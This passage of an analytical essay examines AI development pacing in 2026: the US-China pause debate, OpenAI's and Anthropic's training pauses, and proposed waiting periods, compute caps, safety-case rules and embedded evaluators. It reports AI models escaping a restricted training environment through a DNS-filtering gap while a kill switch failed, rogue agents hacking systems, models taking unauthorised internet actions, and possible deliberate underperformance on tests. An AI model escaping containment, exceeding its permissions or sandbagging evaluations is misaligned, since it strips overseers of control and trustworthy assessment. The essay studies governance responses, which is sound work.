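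The models also differ on the effect of smaller disasters. Tan expects them not to slow a race, because the winner still takes nearly everything. In Roussel and colleagues' model, anything that makes governments more afraid of losing control raises C and makes a pause more likely. They point to letters from experts, new government safety institutes and a 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. But their model requires governments to be afraid, and governments can found safety institutes without being willing to give up a race.

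The Hugging Face incident gives each side some support. OpenAI slowed down, and researchers at Tsinghua CISS, an international security institute at a Chinese university, cited the incident as a reason for more communication with the United States. Neither government responded by offering to pause.

### The argument about China

The US government's main argument against a pause is that China would use it to pull ahead. Bessent says China would not join a pause. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November, he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.

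The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, made a similar case in 2025 against a proposed ban on superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues quote its warning that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute noted that Alibaba had just announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment.

This is a convincing argument against a long pause by the United States alone. If American companies stopped for a year or two, they would probably lose their lead of about seven months. But it gives little reason to oppose a two-week pause, and no reason to oppose one that China joined and inspectors could verify.

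It is uncertain whether China would join a pause. At the November summit in Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, but this is weak evidence because the country that is behind benefits when the one ahead slows down. An offer to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres would be much stronger evidence. The American position could also become self-fulfilling. If the United States rules out a pause whatever China does, Chinese leaders have good reason to assume that their rival will keep racing, which is the assumption behind the suicide region.

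### A channel for incidents

The two governments have taken a smaller step. On September 20, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country alert the other to AI incidents. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), the talks left out American controls on chip exports. Trump and Xi then met in Washington. Their summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but both governments announced a communication channel for incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. They also agreed to strengthen crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

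By mid-November, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither measure limits how fast anyone develops AI.

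The channel could still prevent a war. In the earlier example, a government considered sabotage because checking a report took three months. If a call could show within a day whether the report was true, sabotage would still have an 80% chance of working afterwards, and the expected loss from checking first would be 10.5, half that of attacking at once. But a government secretly seeking dominance would deny it. The channel is better suited to accidents, because the country responsible wants the other side to know that it did not mean to attack.

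Even then, a government can pass on only what its companies have found out and chosen to tell it.

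## What developers did when progress sped up in 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training twice, Anthropic paused some of its own and later postponed its next large training run, and the leaders of four rival companies called for a slower pace. If faster progress drives out caution, we would expect frontier developers to have cut their checks and stopped nothing. How much these events count against that claim depends on what the companies gave up and why.

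### The staff statement in July

On June 4, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. At the end of July, the staff statement *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so it did not stop any training or require the companies to give anything up.

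Management supported the text, although the press called it a petition. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. John Schulman, chief scientist of the smaller developer Thinking Machines, went further, hoping that companies would start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government got involved.

OpenAI had by then stopped some work for a more immediate reason, the Hugging Face incident. Right after the incident, it halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a limited, more secure way of running code fairly quickly, then decided job by job what could resume.

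### OpenAI's pause in August

After its finding about Astra on August 7, OpenAI paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. Its own framework required it to slow down at that point, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a broader slowdown on August 18. The company had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

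OpenAI continued much of its work during the pause, including smaller training runs and tests of its models' behavior. By its own account, Astra jobs that met the new security standard also continued, while many others waited for space on more secure systems, with safety research given priority. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026) describes this more broadly as a suspension of training on Astra. Liu's *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Altman still expected to release a new model soon and that the pause would delay later ones. OpenAI released Astra 16 days after announcing the pause.

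OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the slowdown but gave no figure. It was also having a weaker year than Anthropic, its main rival. Liu cites reports that OpenAI's revenue grew by 18% between the first and second quarters, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter.

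Anthropic did not follow at first. On August 14, it had said that its most capable models needed no pause if it kept to the safeguards in its risk report (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*). By September 2, however, it had paused some of its own training after hacks by rogue agents (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay arguing that companies should spread superintelligence as widely as possible. PYMNTS presents this as Meta speeding up, but the essay doesn't show how fast Meta was training its models.

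OpenAI's announcement came late for Anthropic to have been following its example. Cailian Press, a Chinese news agency, worked out in *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026) that OpenAI's two-week pause must have begun about two weeks before the announcement, and Liu writes that some of the work had already resumed. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a developer that stops can lead its rival to stop only once the rival notices. A company that announces its pause only as it ends gives competitors no chance to exploit the pause or join it.

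### The joint calls of September 12

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time on a Saturday. An hour later Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis, by then chairman of Google DeepMind, at 7 p.m. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives this timeline and notes that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown.

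The statements did not stop any training, but two commitments came with them. Anthropic promised to host embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with offices, badges and company laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Altman also announced that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, report that Altman distinguished pacing from stopping. He said progress would stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and he thought the tradeoff was well worth making. He added that OpenAI did not need to wait for a new law, or for an exemption from the antitrust rules that can stop competitors from agreeing to slow down.

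Berkowitz observed that no one in China was having a similar change of heart. Amodei had already written in his essay that democracies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. David Sacks, a former Trump official, thought even this limited proposal was insincere. That night he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, their calls for a slowdown were "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to have the rules written in their own favour.

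### The September pause and the White House Accord

Eight days later, OpenAI did pause training and evaluation of its most capable models, because it had lost control of a model again. On September 20, an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of internet address lookups. The kill switch then failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The pause lasted until October 1.

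This pause was a few days shorter than the one in August but broader, halting evaluation as well as training. It did not cover weaker models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the changes that followed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also now requires a review and a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a model is safe enough) before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

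OpenAI's rivals had no reason to wait during its pauses. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was in the public rankings by October, so Google was probably finishing it while OpenAI's strongest models were idle. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and published the weights of its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November, so it was very likely training or testing the new model during one or both of the pauses.

On September 29, the tenth day of OpenAI's pause, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for AI in general. Under the Accord's voluntary commitments, each company is to set up an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor. Amodei writes that the Accord also encourages steps similar to embedded evaluators. Reuters reported on December 3, in *Trump's AI task force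 sets deadline for external auditor*, that the companies had until December 31 to set up the teams and hire the auditors, and that minimum standards for their internal controls were due by January 31, 2027.

None of these terms limits how fast anyone trains, and the signatories had three months before they needed an auditor. No Chinese company signed. But the Accord committed Meta and SpaceX to outside checks, and until September neither Zuckerberg nor Musk had shown much interest in slowing down.

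### Anthropic's delay in November

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). He calls a delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He says no security incident prompted it. Anthropic wanted better protection for the new model's weights and better alignment before starting. The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

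Anthropic kept selling its existing models. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference (running trained models) to safety work (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). For a company short of good researchers, this may be a bigger sacrifice than the six-week delay. By then, Anthropic had also begun working with embedded evaluators, as it had promised in September. It added an experimental 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones.

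Anthropic's share price rose by 15.9% on the day Amodei's essay came out. The company had gone public on November 19, raising $81 billion, the most in any initial public offering. One day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, and other news may have moved the price, but the delay clearly didn't cause a sell-off. AI stocks had fallen in September after the leaders of all the top companies called for a slowdown, so perhaps investors fear a slower industry more than a six-week delay at one company.

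On the day Amodei published his essay, OpenAI, which was level with Anthropic on Epoch's index, announced no new delay. But Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay that day, proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real. Anthropic had only just released Fable 5.2, and developers often have a gap between large runs, when they can use their computing power for later stages of training. Another commenter replied that staff would expose a fake delay. That is plausible, and the embedded evaluators could also check Anthropic's original date.

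### Did danger cause the restraint?

The timing suggests that it did, at least at OpenAI. The company stopped work after the break-in in July, after the Astra results in August and after the escape in September. According to Liu, evidence also came from outside in early August, when Britain's AI Security Institute reported that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a routine test.

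Both companies also cited the speed of progress as a reason for caution. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in August that the company was putting more effort into safeguards because it expected its models to improve much faster than before, according to Cailian Press. Amodei attributed his change of mind in September to the acceleration and the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents, if it was as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

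Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Pachocki also spoke of an urgent need to prepare for the same kind of development outside OpenAI. So although the prospect of competitors catching up can make a developer less careful, it can also make the developer more careful if it expects to need good defences when they do.

Developers also face pressure from staff who can see the danger. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without the pause. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and several other senior people had recently left. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new Anthropic recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies then almost always take more interest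 in the practice. Amodei is not a neutral source, but the effect is plausible, because companies competing for scarce and worried researchers have a reason to be cautious.

Danger explains Anthropic's decisions less well. In mid-August, a month after the Hugging Face incident, the company still thought it didn't need to pause, and it says nothing in particular happened before the November delay.

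### Rules that suit the leaders

Others besides Sacks suspected that the companies wanted rules to protect their position. Amodei's September plan would let leading American companies agree on common standards and limits with government support, and would keep controls on chip exports to China. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies from one country would be deciding how fast everyone may develop AI. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) adds that expensive standards could keep out smaller and Chinese competitors, and that a voluntary slowdown could prevent stricter laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders' proposed ban on superintelligence.

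The companies would probably benefit in these ways, and they must know it. But a wish for favourable rules explains their calls for regulation better than it explains their pauses. OpenAI stopped training in August without getting any rule in return, and Anthropic postponed a run while its competitors were free to continue. Both companies slowed down a little without waiting for the government, which was Sacks's test.

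Amodei's proposals for a law also go further than an incumbent would need. He wants to block the training of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, which would affect Anthropic before most others. He wants any federal law to be a minimum that states may exceed, whereas a company that mainly wanted comfortable rules would more likely ask for a weak national law that overrides the states. Still, someone can sincerely support a strict rule that also favours large companies, since they can best afford to comply.

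### The stock market

In August both companies were preparing to sell shares, and a pause can look prudent to investors. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, mentions the suspicion that the companies wanted to rein in enormous spending before listing, or had run out of computing power. Liu reports a theory from Chinese internet users that "paused for safety" might become the standard excuse for a training run that went badly. The EconoTimes article suggests that a coordinated pause would be a convenient explanation for a plateau in performance.

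The plateau did not appear, as the best scores on Epoch's index kept rising through the autumn. A failed run is harder to rule out, because outsiders can't see the runs that companies abandon. But Astra succeeded, and OpenAI called the run it had on hold in August "planned", so that run had probably not started. A company that was only short of computing power would also be unlikely to add monitoring that uses so much of it.

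The share sales are evidence both for and against a financial motive. OpenAI gave up its listing for the year, which suggests it wasn't trying to please the market. But its losses were growing and its revenue was well below Anthropic's, so it may have been glad of a reason to wait. Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after its own sale, when the news could no longer reduce the $81 billion. However, some of Anthropic's investors had wanted Amodei to talk less about catastrophe, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), and he continued anyway.

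### Cheap words and short pauses

The simplest objection is that the companies gave up little by what they said and did. This is true of the July statement and largely true of September 12. It also fits the Accord, which requires little that most signatories had not already accepted. A company that pauses because its model is too dangerous also advertises the model, and Cailian Press called OpenAI's August announcement the latest American fashion for showing off a powerful model.

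OpenAI did pause twice, but for less than four weeks in total. On August 19, Axios wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither is stopping". Such short pauses are still consistent with real fear. A developer that feared both the danger and its rivals would probably stop when something went wrong and start again as soon as it could defend the decision. If so, danger explains why OpenAI paused when it did, and competition helps explain why the pauses were so short.

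### How far the evidence goes

The events of 2026 show that developers can still pause when progress is fast. Progress was probably faster than before, yet the two leading developers both halted valuable work, OpenAI for the first time. They did this while almost level with each other, when pausing alone should have been hardest. There is no sign that either developer's pause led a rival to speed up.

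The evidence fits a milder version of the claim, that competition reduces caution without eliminating it. OpenAI spent six months on GPT-4's safety work, when it had no close rival, but released Astra, a far more dangerous model, only 27 days after the first evidence of critical hacking ability. The two periods are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI was surely testing Astra before that evidence appeared and has better tools now. Anthropic's February decision to drop its unconditional promise to pause also fits the milder claim.

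Public scores can't yet show how the pauses affected progress. OpenAI's best score rose by eight points in the twelve weeks after Astra's release, compared with about three on the old trend. But a pause in training mainly delays later models, as Altman said in August, so any effect may not appear until 2027.

All four training stoppages were at OpenAI and Anthropic, and each company chose what to stop, how long to stop it and what to tell the public. Companies that considered a pause and decided against it had no reason to say so. With so few cases, and only those that companies chose to disclose, nobody can estimate how much more or less careful developers become as progress speeds up.

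Nobody knows what developers would have done if progress had been slower. Less capable models might not have broken into anything in 2026, and developers might then not have paused. Or the same accidents might have happened two years later, to companies with more time to deal with each one. Fast progress brought forward both the danger and the response to it, which is different from making developers more cautious at any given level of danger.

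January will be a harder test for Anthropic than anything in 2026. It has said it will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its safety work by then. If OpenAI or Google has a better model on the market at that point, each further week of waiting will hurt Anthropic more than each of the first six did.

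## Measures that limit pace, and how much time they buy

If a common rule made every frontier developer wait, Anthropic would not risk falling behind with each extra week it spent on safety in January. The rule would have to limit pace itself, because Gan found that the White House Accord leaves the rewards for speed unchanged. Most proposals either restrict what developers may put into AI research or require them to show that a model is safe before they go further. Embedded evaluators could let rivals check that everyone was keeping to the limit.

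### Waiting periods

A waiting period slows the loop in which each model helps to build the next. In November, Amodei proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the period. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomes the idea on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, but wants a longer wait. In the summer, the group had suggested nine months.

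The rule constrains developers more when progress is fast. If each model needs its predecessor's help, a 90-day period allows at most about four new models a year, however quickly the models work. If AI turns out to contribute little to research, the rule would barely slow developers, so the AI Futures Project thinks people who doubt rapid recursive self-improvement might accept it. Customers would probably also get a new model before the developer's own researchers could use it, reversing the usual deployment lag.

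To enforce the rule, auditors would have to check whether a new model's work counted as AI research. The AI Futures Project expects this to be feasible with practice. It would like exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, unless they made the rule too complicated or too easy to abuse. A developer could evade the rule by labelling its research as testing, or by running the new model on computers that the auditors didn't watch. Because Amodei's version covers only significantly more capable models, a developer might also divide one large improvement into several small ones.

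### Why six weeks buys two or three days

On December 1, Lifland published estimates of how much time these measures would buy:

| Measure | What it delays | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
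| 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| One six-week delay to pre-training | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |

The figures for the longer waiting period assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements, which Lifland calls generous. The figures for the 14-day period assume that a developer follows it throughout the takeoff, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment.

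The last figure is so small because Anthropic postponed a training run but not the research behind it. Its staff and existing models can keep finding better methods, which the postponed run will use. Anthropic loses only the help the new model would have given its researchers during the six-week delay. If the new model would make research 6% faster, the delay sets research back by 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days. (This is a rough illustration, not the group's own calculation.) The delay also happens only once, while a waiting period applies to every model, including later ones that will do much more of the research.

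Amodei can still be right that six weeks is a substantial delay for a company. Anthropic may have to sell its next model six weeks later than planned, even though dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have otherwise. The estimate covers only the pre-training delay, so moving more than 100 staff to safety work should delay them somewhat further.

Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pre-training delay. Each waiting-period figure is the middle of a wide range and depends heavily on how much AI contributes to research. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, because companies have good reason to give researchers more computing power for experiments as they become more productive. If so, a rule about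 which models researchers may use would delay progress less than METR's figure suggests, and a limit on their computing power would delay it more.

### Caps on research computing

A cap limits the share of computing power that a developer may use to make models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that cuts the share it uses for capabilities from 66% to 20% and raises the share it uses for customers from 19% to 51%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in the intelligence explosion, the very rapid progress they expect once AI automates AI research.

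That year may be the time a company needs to regain its former computing power for research. Cutting research's share of computing power from 66% to 15% leaves less than a quarter of the former amount. If the company's total computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, research will be back at the old amount after about 13 months. A fixed cap therefore delays growth in research computing but doesn't lower the growth rate. A lasting slowdown would require a falling cap or fewer new chips. In the model from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, but the model excludes the possibility of a takeoff driven by software alone.

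Tadepalli borrows a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that gives a sense of how much slower research would be immediately after the cut:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

Cutting the research share from 66% to 15% would roughly halve the rate of software progress if labour stayed constant. If AI models did all the work and ran on the same restricted chips, labour would shrink too, and progress would fall to 23% of its former rate.

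For the cap to work, auditors need to know how a company uses its chips. Larsen and Dean want each company to log every job, classify it using AI and people, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. Anything that improves capabilities counts towards the cap, even if it also helps safety. In the longer version, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest a report every two weeks, describing about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company says do not improve capabilities.

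Dean and Larsen admit that this basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing power, a company that reports 15% might be using 21%. It could hide the difference by renting computers elsewhere or describing capability research as safety research. To counter mislabelling, the AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish most of the code and results from their required safety work. A company that hid capability research in its safety work would then be paying for research that also benefits its rivals. Full publication removes the incentive to race in Gan's model for much the same reason.

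Waiting periods need the same accounts as caps, because a developer can break either rule on chips that nobody monitors. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) therefore calls for audited accounts first. It is less clear which limit should come next. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), which calls waiting periods "deployment lags", rates caps as equally good or slightly better. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect later, when models do most of the research and the danger is probably greater. Elifland and romeo would ideally use both.

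Limits on computing power may help more by freeing it for safety work than by delaying new capabilities. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares taking extra computing power for safety from customers with taking it from capability research. Only the cuts to capability research delay new capabilities. Yet when a regulator takes the power from customers early in the takeoff, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, within one percentage point of the result under the best rule tested that also cuts research. Gan limits the length of any delay and the loss of service to customers, which helps to explain the result. The regulator also has to stop developers from speeding up their research in response, as they do in Gan's earlier model when they take safety work more seriously.

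### Safety-case rules

A government could let developers move to each new level of capability only when they have a good safety case for it, instead of setting a speed. This would in effect enforce the safety threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Companies could move quickly when safety research went well but would otherwise have to wait. Unlike a cap, this approach would also give them a reason to choose designs that are less efficient but easier to monitor. Amodei prefers it for the most capable models.

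In the summer, the AI Futures Project called a version of it the ideal system, if a government could run it competently. Outside assessors would estimate how much risk each company was about to take, and the company would have to stay below a limit, such as a 1% chance per month of an irreversible AI takeover. If three companies each took that risk for 18 months, the total chance of a takeover would be about 42%. The AI Futures Project chose such a high limit because it assumed that American companies also had to stay ahead of China.

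By November 30, the same group was arguing against relying on such rules for now. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares them to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may work less well than the driver expects. A company that stops just before a model becomes too dangerous to use will also have developed most of the methods behind it, and a thief could steal them.

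Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Assessors would have to rely on their own judgement while companies pressed them for approval, and might end up approving dangerous work. A company could also deliberately make its models do badly in tests, though the AI Futures Project thinks assessors could detect this by training a model on the tested tasks and reviewing the company's research.

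The second objection seems the more serious one today. METR's judgement on the models Anthropic had in July came out sixteen weeks later. A safety-case rule would act as a long waiting period if assessors waited for such work before approving a model, but it would hardly slow anyone if they approved models without that evidence. Westover prefers a cap or a six-month waiting period while researchers develop better ways to assess risk.

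### Embedded evaluators and the dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators address suspicion between companies. In his September essay, Amodei gave them the job of checking that a company keeps its safety commitments, reporting incidents, and examining how the company trains its models. If they report a broken limit quickly, a company has less time to cheat undetected, so cheating is less tempting.

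Amodei compares evaluators who work inside AI companies to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Bank supervisors have legal powers, however, while METR works at Anthropic by invitation. A company could show evaluators its best-run projects, avoid putting awkward discussions in writing, or block publication of what they find. Evaluators with access to internal systems are harder to mislead, but they still depend on employees for much of what they need to know. METR would have learned less from its interviews at Anthropic if the staff had feared for their jobs.

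A dispute at OpenAI shows why employees might have such fears. On October 9, less than a month after Altman promised to admit embedded evaluators, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they had been involved in the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had brought in METR for it.

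OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired disagree about the reason for the dismissals. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI models monitorable. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. The three feared that OpenAI's statements about their dismissal had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

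Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something important. OpenAI gave no details that would let outsiders judge. Even if the dismissals were justified, employees who cannot tell which conversations with METR are safe have good reason to say less. Companies could reduce this problem by agreeing in writing what staff may tell evaluators, requiring evaluators to keep trade secrets confidential, and promising not to punish staff who keep to the agreement. The AI Futures Project thinks interviews with well-protected whistleblowers might even be enough to verify compliance with a limit on computing power, if the penalties for cheating were harsh.

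### Competition law

Companies that agree with each other to improve their products more slowly risk breaking competition law, even if their purpose is safety. On September 18, six days after the joint calls for a slower pace, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They want to represent paying subscribers across the United States. They say that the companies agreed to slow down and that customers will get less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

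The plaintiffs accept that each company may decide on its own to slow down, but they object to companies deciding this together. They say it is dangerous to leave safety to private agreements between profit-making companies. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination on pace would need an antitrust waiver.

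This makes it harder for developers to coordinate a slower pace without a government. In a coordination game, public promises to slow down help because they shape what rivals expect, but the plaintiffs treat such promises as evidence of an agreement. Sharing safety research is probably much easier to defend, because it doesn't have to deprive customers of anything. A law that set the limit would avoid most of the problem, since companies would be obeying it instead of making a deal.

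Lawyers and critics disagree about whether companies need an antitrust exemption in the meantime. Contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) debated whether existing law can distinguish genuine safety cooperation from a cartel, or whether companies need clearer guidance. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks. Their suspicion is reasonable, because a broad exemption could also protect agreements on prices or customers. An exemption would be easier to justify if it covered only published limits that outsiders could check. OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay needed no exemption, because each company acted alone.

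### Pacing by democracies or a deal with China

Amodei and the AI Futures Project both want slower progress, but they disagree about how much. In his second essay, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that AI will bring great benefits. He believes careful developers can make the risks very small. Under his plan, democracies would lead and also seek an understanding with China.

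Lifland replies that making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. The AI Futures Project therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. Under its plan, if China insisted on racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Westover adds that a company that stops is more believable than one that promises to stop later.

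Most of the disagreement is about how long alignment research will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would help greatly. His waiting period would add at most about five months by Lifland's estimate, so his safety-case rule would have to provide the rest. A 15% cap might add a year. An American halt could add about as much, since the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need roughly a year to catch up. It puts the present gap at only four to eight months, but Chinese developers would progress more slowly without new American models and methods to copy. If an extra year is enough, the United States may not need a deal with China, but if alignment research needs five, no American measure would provide nearly enough time.

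*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States can slow down more than its lead in months suggests, because its real advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China. If American developers were limited to using 15% of their computing power for capability research, they would still have 1.35 times China's entire computing power for that research. But competing companies would divide that total. If four companies shared it equally, each would have about a third of what China has, and China could concentrate its own resources in one project. Parrack treats this as one of the main objections.

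The AI Futures Project's plan could bring the larger benefit, but it depends on an agreement that neither government has offered to make. If negotiations failed, the United States would have used up part of its lead. Westover's fallback includes sabotaging Chinese projects to regain time, which could set off the conflict that the plan is meant to prevent. Amodei's plan is easier to start, but it relies on safety research succeeding within a short and uncertain period.

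### The case against an imposed slowdown

Some opponents of a slowdown fear that it would become permanent. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) attributes recent progress largely to a surge of investment that would be hard to restart. It argues that a pause would probably lead to years of stagnation, and that never building superintelligence would be worse than accepting a moderate risk of extinction.

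KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a halt is unlikely to be permanent, because people would not forget about such a useful technology. A cap should worry investors less than a halt. In Larsen and Dean's example, the company has more than twice as much computing power for paying customers after the cut as before. But investors are also paying for future growth, so some might still leave.

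A slowdown could also end in a burst of progress. A company under a 15% cap could more than quadruple its research computing on the day the cap ended. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* concludes that a limit on training leads to rapid progress later only if developers can largely catch up after the limit ends suddenly or they evade it. A government could avoid a sudden end by raising the cap gradually, but this would fail if China overtook the United States and Congress abandoned the cap in a panic.

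Others object to the power governments would gain. *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) warns of growing ties between AI developers and American security agencies. An executive order in June had already invited developers to let the government review their most capable models for up to 30 days before giving them to other partners. A power to block models would go much further than that voluntary programme. Safety-case rules carry the greatest risk of abuse, because an assessor's judgement can hide a political motive. A cap on computing treats companies more equally, and auditors can check it by counting chip-hours.

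A badly timed slowdown could lose much of its benefit. According to *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, complete pauses do not give society the most time at the capability levels where it needs time most. The essay recommends limits on computing power for research, which a government can tighten as the danger grows. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) also opposes a pause but expects governments to try pacing before long. He worries that they will adopt a flawed version because nobody has worked out a good one. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with small trials, such as requiring companies to spend 5 to 20% of their computing power on safety research that they publish.
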